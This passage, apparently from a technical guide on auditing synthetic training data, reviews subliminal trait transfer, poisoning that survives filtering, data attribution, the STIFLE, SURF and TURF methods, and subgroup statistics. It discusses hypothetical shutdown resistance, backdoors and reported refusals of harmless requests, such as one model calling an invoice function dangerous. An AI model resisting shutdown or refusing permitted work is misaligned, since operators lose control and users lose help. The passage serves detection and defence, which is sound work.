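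They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and, for comparison, another copy on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction. For dolphins and eagles, they repeated the experiment with sentences that insulted the animal, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how much more often the first copy named the animal as its favourite than the second did.

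| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | not tested |

An auditor who scored the insulting sentences for affection towards dolphins would conclude that the data were tilted against dolphins, but training on those sentences made the student fonder of dolphins. Frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain the result, because the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect.

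The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and no person systematically checked the paraphrases. The experiment also does not show whether a disposition such as resistance to correction would pass through paraphrases. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. This could work even when the data look clean, but the auditor would have to know which traits to test for.

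### How general is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits dependably. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. In their experiments, the transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

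This result depends on the learning rate and the amount of data. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank. Tuning it separately for each rank lets low-rank models learn the trait from 10,000 lists of numbers, but high ranks and full fine-tuning need far more data. Full fine-tuning has no effect with 10,000 lists at any learning rate, but comes close to the LoRA results as the number of lists approaches a million. The failure at 10,000 lists is therefore weak evidence of safety for a company that takes a million examples from one generator.

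Results also differ between studies of similar models. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe found that when the teacher had a system prompt, Llama 3.1 students named its favourite animal almost every time.

Nief and colleagues also found that the transfer depends on the system prompt. In one setting, a Qwen student fine-tuned with its default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and in 12.9% without one. This makes the trait less likely to appear everywhere, but easier to miss. An auditor should test the student with both the system prompt from training and those it will be used with.

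An auditor who only counts answers can be misled even when using the right prompt. In one full fine-tuning run on 500,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher, the student almost never named cats during the first thousand steps, although the probability it assigned to the word was already rising. An auditor with access to these probabilities could have noticed the trait earlier.

Rewriting the data does not reliably remove hidden tilt. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that student models still acquired the trait from paraphrased data in many configurations. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that some poisoning survives filtering even when the defender knows exactly what method the poisoner used.

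### Tracing a trait back to its rows

When the content of the rows reveals nothing suspicious, an auditor can try to estimate which rows cause a behaviour. Data attribution does this with gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's weights. In the simplest version, the auditor supplies an unwanted answer, such as "dog" in reply to a question about favourite animals. The method then ranks training examples by how closely their gradients match the direction of the gradient for that answer.

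Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three such methods on three models, with three animals for each. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most consistent method worked well for dogs, where the top-ranked 30% of the number lists produced the full effect, but less well for elephants. In OLMo-3-7B, ranking whole lists had almost no value except for dogs.

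Ranking individual tokens generally worked better. Weckbecker and colleagues suggest that the signal sits in a few tokens scattered over many lists, so averaging over a list dilutes it even within a single row.

These methods cannot discover an unknown trait, because the auditor has to name the behaviour first. In these experiments, the researchers also calculated the scores with a model that already had the preference. Attribution is therefore better suited to tracing a known fault than to clearing a dataset before training.

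### STIFLE: looking for what a teacher's datasets share

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method that does not require the auditor to name the trait. STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles) assumes that a teacher's trait affects a student in much the same way whatever the teacher writes about, while the skills the student learns vary from task to task.

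The auditor needs the original model and several datasets that one teacher wrote for different tasks. The auditor fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each dataset and subtracts the original weights from the new ones, which gives one update per dataset. The next step is to calculate the average update, Δ̄, and a matrix S that records how much the updates vary in each direction. The estimated direction of the trait is

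û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which the updates vary a lot. Suppose the updates average 1 in the direction of the trait, with a variance of 0.01, and 5 in the direction of a skill, with a variance of 4. The average update points mostly towards the skill. If the updates vary independently in the two directions, multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance, which gives 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

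Egan and colleagues measure a direction's inconsistency as

ρ = variance / average².

They prove that the method finds the trait under three assumptions. First, the trait must push every update in the same direction and be much more consistent than any skill. Second, its strength must not rise and fall with the skills, as it might if a task required the trait. Third, effects peculiar to each dataset must cancel out in the average. The share of the estimate that points away from the trait is then at most (ρ of the trait / ρ of the most consistent skill)², plus a small error. In the example, ρ is 0.01 for the trait and 0.16 for the skill, so the squared ratio is 0.4%.

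They tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with teacher models that preferred particular animals. The ten tasks included continuing lists of numbers, writing code and summarising news. For each task they evaluated, they estimated the trait's direction from the other nine and removed some of it from that task's update. In the results they highlight, which cover owls and butterflies on five tasks, removing the right amount always eliminated the preference without harming performance on the task.

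To find out what the direction represented, they moved the weights much further along it. The model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, so a reader could name the trait without guessing it beforehand. With still larger changes, the answers became incoherent.

The method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find. A harmless house style could also be consistent across everything a teacher writes, so someone has to interpret the result. The evidence is limited to animal preferences in one model, with one form of fine-tuning. The teacher also had the same instruction for every task, which made the trait more likely to be consistent, as the method assumes.

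### Traits that only some datasets pass on

Egan and colleagues call STIFLE's failure on unevenly transferred traits "largely benign". They argue that such traits will not appear across the range of contexts that would make them a safety concern. This is reasonable when a trait fails to transfer at all. In their summarisation task, for example, a love of whales transferred almost perfectly but a love of giraffes did not transfer, so there was no love of giraffes to remove.

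But the experiments on conditional misalignment showed that a trait can be dangerous even if it appears in only one context. A model that resists only shutdown requests would look safe in nearly every conversation but fail when its operators most need it to obey.

A trait that is strong in only one dataset can also be a problem. Suppose a teacher writes ten datasets, and only the one with shutdown conversations pushes the student towards resisting shutdown. If that push has a strength of 1 and the other nine datasets have none, the average is 0.1 and the variance is 0.09, so ρ is 9. The trait is far less consistent than the skill in the example, and STIFLE would suppress it as if it were a skill. A student trained on all ten datasets could still learn it.

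Training on each dataset separately could hide such a trait in another way. If one dataset included poison that works only when mixed with clean data, as in homeopathic learning, the update from training on that dataset alone might contain no usable trace of the backdoor.

STIFLE might still find a conditional trait if the teacher passes it on through everything it writes, because the student's weights could change consistently even though the behaviour appears only under certain conditions. Egan and colleagues leave backdoors and other conditional traits to future work. Even if the method found the right direction, the auditor might have to amplify it under the right prompt to recognise the trait.

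## Designs that combine a fixed list with open search

An auditor who runs both a fixed list and an open search on the same dataset has to decide how much to trust each kind of result. Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades when checking whether a treatment that works on average also works in subgroups such as women or diabetics. They can either name the subgroups before a trial or find them in the results afterwards.

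### Star signs and heart attacks

A well-known warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group's *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988) reported that 9.4% of patients given aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 11.8% of those given a placebo. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the editors of *The Lancet* wanted a table of results by subgroup, and the researchers agreed on condition that its first line compared star signs. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% in patients born under Gemini or Libra and to lower them by 28% in everyone else.

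The standard errors of these figures were 13 and 5 percentage points, so the gap of 37 points is about 2.7 times its standard error. A test of this one comparison would give a p-value just under 0.01. But twelve star signs form 66 pairs, so a gap that large between some pair is not surprising.

The ISIS-2 researchers concluded that the overall result was the best estimate of aspirin's effect for a Gemini. They were equally wary of medical subgroups. Aspirin did not seem to help diabetics or patients who had already had a heart attack, but these differences were about as large as the one between star signs. The result for patients with a previous heart attack made little sense, because aspirin clearly reduced further heart attacks in the same patients (38 among 1,454, compared with 66 among 1,483 on placebo).

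The trial also confirmed a subgroup finding from older data. Animal experiments suggested that clot-dissolving drugs would work only within a few hours, but pooled results from earlier small trials suggested a benefit even after six hours. ISIS-2 therefore included a planned analysis by time since the pain began. The clot-dissolving drug streptokinase lowered the odds of death by 18% in patients who entered the trial 7 to 24 hours after onset.

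Few subgroup findings are retested. *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* (Wallach and colleagues, 2017) examined 117 claims from the abstracts of 64 trials. Only 46 were supported by a statistically significant difference between subgroups. Of those 46, researchers had planned 13 in advance and corrected one for multiple testing. Later studies properly retested five of the 46 and confirmed none.

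Cancer trials have the same weakness. Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, found 4,148 subgroup effects in 379 trials. Only one trial corrected for the number of tests. The trials produced 101 claims that a treatment worked differently in some group. Sherry and colleagues rated seven of these moderately credible and none highly credible.

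A subgroup effect may fail to replicate even when the subgroup was prespecified. Packer, Schiattarella and colleagues (2026), in *Does Characterization of Phenotypic Heterogeneity Provide Mechanistic Insights*, describe PRAISE-1, a trial of amlodipine for heart failure. Its researchers planned in advance to compare patients with and without coronary artery disease. The drug showed no benefit overall, but among patients without coronary disease, those taking it had 46% fewer deaths, and the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.004. The same team then ran PRAISE-2 in patients without coronary disease, using the same protocol and dose, and found no benefit.

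Even a p-value far below the usual limit doesn't guarantee that a subgroup finding is real. *The heterogeneous treatment effect of adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids* (2026) cites a trial in which the benefit of surgery on neck arteries varied with the patient's month of birth (p < 0.001). It concludes that the best test of a subgroup finding is replication in data that nobody had seen when the analysis was planned.

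### What regulators ask for

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019) sorts the factors that define subgroups into three categories before a trial. If researchers have strong reason to expect different responses, they should usually run separate trials. If a difference is plausible, the factor defines a key subgroup, which assessors examine first. They look at the remaining factors mainly for completeness.

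The guideline's criteria for assessing a surprising result are whether researchers had good reason to expect it, whether it makes biological sense and whether it appears in other data. Merely listing a factor does not count as having expected a difference. But lack of a plan is no reason to dismiss a bad result, since a company could otherwise protect its drug by planning very little.

The agency advises against correcting exploratory subgroup results for multiple testing, because assessors use them only to decide where to look next. It even recommends significance levels above 5%. The protection against false alarms comes from the follow-up instead.

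US guidance is moving in a similar direction. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA issues revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026), the draft includes planned analysis and consistency across subgroups among the factors for weighing supporting evidence. It also says the usual significance threshold may be too lenient for a drug that was unlikely to work in the first place. The same reasoning applies to a slice that an algorithm picked from 100,000 candidates.

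### Where the comparison with medicine fails

An audit needs some secret random checks because someone who poisons the data may read the auditor's list. Clinical trials don't need such checks because they rarely face an adversary.

New patients are also hard to recruit. ISIS-2 needed almost three years and 417 hospitals, which helps to explain why so few subgroup findings get a second test. A generator can write 500 more shutdown conversations in minutes, so an auditor with access to it has little excuse not to test a finding again.

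Drug trials and audits also start from different assumptions. A drug that helps most patients probably helps Geminis too, so analysts can reasonably pull a strange subgroup result towards the overall one. Auditors should not do this with tilt, because if a tilt affects 1% of a dataset, the overall average is close to zero, and pulling the estimate for the affected slice towards it would hide the problem.

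### Splitting the error budget

Suppose an auditor is checking the invented office dataset of 100,000 conversations and accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm. The auditor allows a 4% chance for ten listed slices combined, such as shutdown requests, and a 1% chance for an open search. These add up to 5%, so the overall limit holds even if the listed slices and the search use the same rows.

The auditor then splits the dataset at random into two halves. Using only the first half, the auditor searches up to 100,000 slices and keeps the 20 with the largest shifts, whether or not those shifts are statistically significant. The auditor writes down a definition of each slice, applies it to the second half and tests the rows it selects. Tests of the ten listed slices can use rows from both halves, because the auditor defined those slices beforehand.

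| Tests | Share of the budget | Level for each test | Rows needed to detect 0.2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 listed slices | 0.04 | 0.004 | 346 |
| 20 candidates, in the second half | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 467 |
| For comparison: 100,000 slices at once | 0.01 | 0.0000001 | 951 |

The search costs the list very little. With the whole 5% budget, each listed slice would need 333 rows instead of 346.

A candidate that needs 467 rows in the second half has about 934 in the whole dataset, slightly fewer than the 951 needed to test all 100,000 slices at once. But the 467 assumes that the slice has already reached the final 20. If the slices were independent, about 20 clean ones would exceed 3.7 standard errors in the first half by chance. A slice with a tilt of 0.2 SD and 467 rows in that half would rank above them about 73% of the time. It would then pass the second test 80% of the time, so its overall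 chance of detection is about 58%. Raising this to 80% takes about 590 rows in each half, or 1,180 in all. Keeping 100 candidates instead of 20 hardly changes the total.

Splitting therefore reduces the grading but not the number of rows needed. The auditor has to grade 50,000 replies for the search and at most about 12,000 for the 20 candidates, instead of all 100,000.

The main advantage of splitting the data in half is that it allows a valid test of slices that someone describes only after looking at the data. Suppose a person reads a few hundred replies from the first half and notices that the assistant is slow to hand over its work when a message announces a new tool. When this idea is tested on the second half, it counts as one of 20 tests, however many other patterns the person might have noticed.

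The definition does not have to be perfect. Suppose 200 conversations in the second half include an announcement that the assistant will be replaced, and have a tilt of 0.5 SD. A classifier with 80% recall and 60% precision would select 267 rows with an average shift of 0.3 SD, which the test would detect about 92% of the time.

Three precautions keep the second half honest:

- All rows from one template must go into the same half. Otherwise a template's quirk could turn up in the first half and then "confirm" itself in the second.
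- Candidates that share most of their rows should count as one, or a single tilt could fill most of the 20 places.
- If the auditor estimates the reference average from a sample, that sample needs splitting too.

The second half also gives a fairer estimate of a tilt's size, because the auditor did not use scores from that half to choose the slice. Checking the second half cannot rule out a harmless cause, such as a grading model that gives long replies lower scores, because that would affect both halves.

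### Confirming a find with new samples

An auditor with access to the generator can produce more conversations in the suspected context. Because this is a single test, 196 new rows are enough to detect a shift of 0.2 SD. The auditor should choose the number of rows using the second half's estimate of the shift, since the first half's is probably exaggerated.

The auditor needs the same version of the generator, with its original instructions and sampling settings, and any filter that the developer applied afterwards. A filter can cause a tilt by itself, for example if it deletes short replies and the assistant simply agrees to stop in most of them. The auditor also needs new opening messages, because the old ones would reproduce the same templates. If the auditor also sends each message to a trusted model, every row has a comparison.

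New samples let an auditor change one thing at a time, which a fixed dataset does not allow. If the assistant is reluctant to hand over work, the auditor can vary the language, the tone or the operator's job and see where the reluctance stops. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, show how odd the boundary of a context can be. They found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, often denied that simple sums were correct, and they tried many wordings of one sum, 20 times each:

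| Question | Share of answers that denied it |
|---|---|
| 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Will 2+5=7? | 20% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |

The researchers saw no clear pattern in the wording. An auditor who tested only "Is it true that 2+5=7?" would have concluded that the model had no such habit, while one who tested only "Is 2+5=7?" would have thought it universal.

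New samples test the generator, but a tilt can also come from elsewhere. If a poisoner added rows to the dataset by hand, the generator and its new conversations may both be clean. A supplier under suspicion could also provide a different generator for the check. When new samples look clean but the second half of the dataset does not, the auditor should ask how those rows got there before clearing them.

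### Training with and without the slice

Retraining shows whether the tilt changes the trained model, which is what matters most to a developer. Because of homeopathic learning, the auditor has to compare models trained on the full mixture, with the suspect conversations either left in or replaced by clean ones. This requires the original model, the complete dataset, the training settings and the clean replacements. The auditor also needs test prompts for the suspected behaviour, including some from neighbouring contexts, and enough computing power for several training runs.

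An outside auditor will often lack most of this and have to rely on the developer. The order of the checks can reduce the amount of retraining needed. Checking against the second half removes most false candidates, checking against new samples removes more, and only candidates that pass both checks need to be tested by retraining. If poisoning is suspected, however, clean samples from the generator are not a reason to stop.

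If the retrained models behave alike, the tilt may be too weak to matter, or the test prompts may have missed the context where it appears.

### SURF: naming the failure and searching for its contexts

An audit can fix the disposition and leave the context open, which places it between a closed list and a completely open search. Murray and colleagues take this approach in SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), which they use to study what they call chunky post-training. Developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and a model may learn to connect the behaviour with accidental features of its dataset. For example, if the coding examples happen to use formal English, formal English may lead the model to write code.

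SURF works on a finished model. The user writes a rubric for one failure, such as telling users they are wrong when they are right. The tool also needs a pool of attributes, which are short descriptions of prompts such as "the query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues took theirs from the prompts in the fine-tuning data of Tülu 3, which the research institute Ai2 developed. A run then repeats these steps:

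1. Draw up to five attributes for each new prompt and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. A typical round produces 360 prompts.
2. Send each prompt to the model under test, and have a judge score the reply from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. Scores above 70 mean an unmistakable failure.
3. Add the results to a store that keeps only the highest-scoring prompts.
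4. Give each attribute a weight equal to the sum of the scores of the stored prompts that have it, and use these weights for the next draw.

In symbols, the weight of attribute a is

w(a) = Σ sⱼ, summed over the stored prompts j that have attribute a.

Suppose the store holds three prompts. Two ask about an inventor and score 90 and 80, and the third is in Russian and scores 40. The attribute "asks about an inventor" gets a weight of 170 and "is in Russian" gets 40, so the next round draws the inventor attribute about four times as often. The search moves towards contexts that bring out the failure, even though nobody named them.

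The scores usually settle after 5 to 15 rounds. Each run tends to end up in a different area, so the researchers typically ran 15 at once. Searching for one failure in one model therefore takes roughly 27,000 to 81,000 prompts.

They searched seven models for five behaviours in contexts where they did not belong: writing code, analysing a problem while ignoring the user's distress, using mathematics, contradicting the user and refusing a harmless request. The table shows how many of the 75 final prompts from each search produced a real violation.

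| Misplaced behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Analysis | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| Contradiction | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Refusal | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |

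The search kept the worst prompts it could find, so these figures do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. They do show that the failures exist and that their contexts would be hard to list. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with a routine programming function whose name mentioned vouchers and invoices, and called the request dangerous. GPT-5.1 responded with a computer program to a few sentences about what to do in sun, rain or snow. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in a room, Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle and replied that the boy was a donkey.

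The worst of thousands of replies could be flukes, so the researchers tested whether the failures recurred. In nine of the searches, they took the top 45 prompts, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 replies to each version. Except in the searches for misplaced mathematics, the failures generally recurred in tens of percent of replies, and rewording lowered the rates only slightly.

The setting made more difference than the wording. Murray and colleagues ran the main searches without a system prompt. When they added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, failures became much rarer but did not disappear. They tested only single replies, so the results don't cover longer conversations.

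A developer auditing synthetic data could run SURF on the generator before it produces any data. The developer would then add the contexts in which the generator misbehaves to the audit's candidates from the search of the first half. The developer could also run SURF on a model trained on the data, to look for side effects far from the data's subject. In both cases someone has to specify the failure beforehand, and SURF will probably miss a context that no combination of attributes describes.

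SURF is also better suited to finding glaring failures than a mild tilt. If an assistant asks "are you sure?" a little too often, single replies vary so much that the highest scores would mostly reflect chance. An auditor could instead score several replies to each prompt, subtract the scores of a trusted model's replies and use the average difference to guide the search. This would multiply the number of replies to generate and score, and Murray and colleagues did not try it.

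### TURF: from a failure back to the data

Once SURF has found a failure, a second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), searches the training data for its source. This requires access to the data, so the researchers used Tülu 3, whose developers published all of its training data.

In TURF, a language model first describes every training example with ten attributes of the prompt and ten of the response. TURF turns these descriptions into embeddings and sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. To trace a failure, one judge describes the faulty reply without seeing the rubric, so that it doesn't just repeat that the reply broke the rule. A second judge picks the three descriptions most responsible for the failure. For each one, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data and counts how often each prompt cluster appears in the examples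 they came from. The likely trigger is the attribute of the failing prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a user asked an ordinary question in elaborate language. TURF found very formal vocabulary in the prompts behind 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset.

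TURF does not adjust the count for how common an attribute is in the whole dataset, so an attribute found in most prompts could look like the trigger for almost anything. An auditor should compare the attribute's share of the 1,000 matches with its share of the whole dataset.

Some of the causes found were very small parts of the training data. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models. Only 220 of the roughly 940,000 training prompts concern the model's identity, but 212 of the 1,000 matches pointed to questions about who created an AI model.

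Another failure came from about 250 examples, or 0.03% of the data, that teach the model to correct false premises in questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject true premises as well, and denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Each of the 250 answers is correct, so a reviewer would have passed them all. The problem is that the slice has no similar questions with true premises.

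Here the researchers confirmed the cause by retraining models with different numbers of these 250 examples and of true questions with proper answers. Removing the examples or adding true questions made the models reject fewer true facts, while they still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. The 250 examples belong to a dataset of about 11,000 that teaches the model to push back against users. Leaving out that whole dataset made the models reject even fewer true facts, so related data elsewhere in the mixture had been adding to the effect of the 250 examples.

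They also retrained models to find the source of a pattern that Jiang and colleagues had found by searching for correlated features. Tülu 3 ends its maths answers with "I hope it is correct", and more than 100,000 of its training examples contain the phrase. A model trained on the same problems without the phrase never used it, which rules out the original Llama model as the source. Mixing in examples without the phrase made the model use it less often.

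Some accidental links between prompts and behaviour do more harm than a stock phrase. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in its other maths datasets. The assistant uses a Python tool in 65% of that dataset's answers, although Tülu 3 does not have the tool. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary maths problems without changing their meaning, the model pretended to use the tool 50% more often and got fewer answers right.

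These retraining tests covered only supervised fine-tuning. Tülu 3 was then trained on preferences and with reinforcement learning, and the researchers compared the versions published after each stage. Some of the accidental habits grew stronger and others weaker, with no predictable pattern, but they generally did not disappear. A retraining test limited to supervised fine-tuning can therefore show that a slice causes a behaviour, but not how strong that behaviour will be in the final model.

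### Reporting both kinds of finding

Readers of an audit need to know which slices the auditor named beforehand and which came from the search, because they should interpret the same shift differently in each case. The report should include every listed slice and all 20 candidates, not only those that failed.

| Result | Figure to report | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Listed slice with enough rows | Shift with its margin of error, and the smallest shift the test could reliably detect | Tilted, or no sign of a tilt above that size |
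| Listed slice with too few rows | Number of rows | Untested |
| Candidate that passed in the second half | Shift in the second half | Tilted in this dataset |
| Candidate that did not pass | Shifts in both halves | A lead to follow up |

For example, with 1,000 shutdown conversations and a significance level of 0.004, the test has 80% power to detect a shift of 0.12 SD. An auditor who reports a pass should give the detectable shift instead of calling the slice clean.

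For the search, the auditor should report the attributes or embeddings used, the number of slices that could be formed, how the candidates were chosen and whether a person read the data. Each slice's result should appear next to the average for the rest of the dataset, as the European Medicines Agency asks of drug trials. For a confirmed finding, the auditor should also report whether the confirmation came from held-back rows, new samples or retraining, since these establish different things.

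The report should still include candidates that fail the second test, because with a sample of 467 rows that test misses a tilt of 0.2 SD one time in five. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (2025) recommends reporting an unexpected subgroup effect as a hypothesis even if it narrowly misses significance. If a failed candidate concerns something severe, such as resistance to correction, the auditor should order new samples before anyone trains on the data.

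A confirmed finding should join the fixed list from the next dataset onwards, because adding it to the current list would test it again on the rows that suggested it. Like any other entry, it needs a definition, a rubric and borderline examples, and its scope should match the evidence. For example, if the search first found reluctance in response to German messages announcing a replacement for the assistant, but new samples show it for such messages in any language, the entry should cover them all.

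Adding entries to the list only slightly increases the number of rows needed per slice. With 0.04 of the error budget, an eleventh slice raises the number needed to detect 0.2 SD from 346 to 352 per slice, and 20 slices raise it to about 386. Grading and maintenance add more work, since every entry needs clean reference conversations and a classifier that still works on new data. An entry that has passed in many successive datasets, and whose failure would do limited harm, can move to the pool for random checks, so that a more recently found context can take its permanent place.
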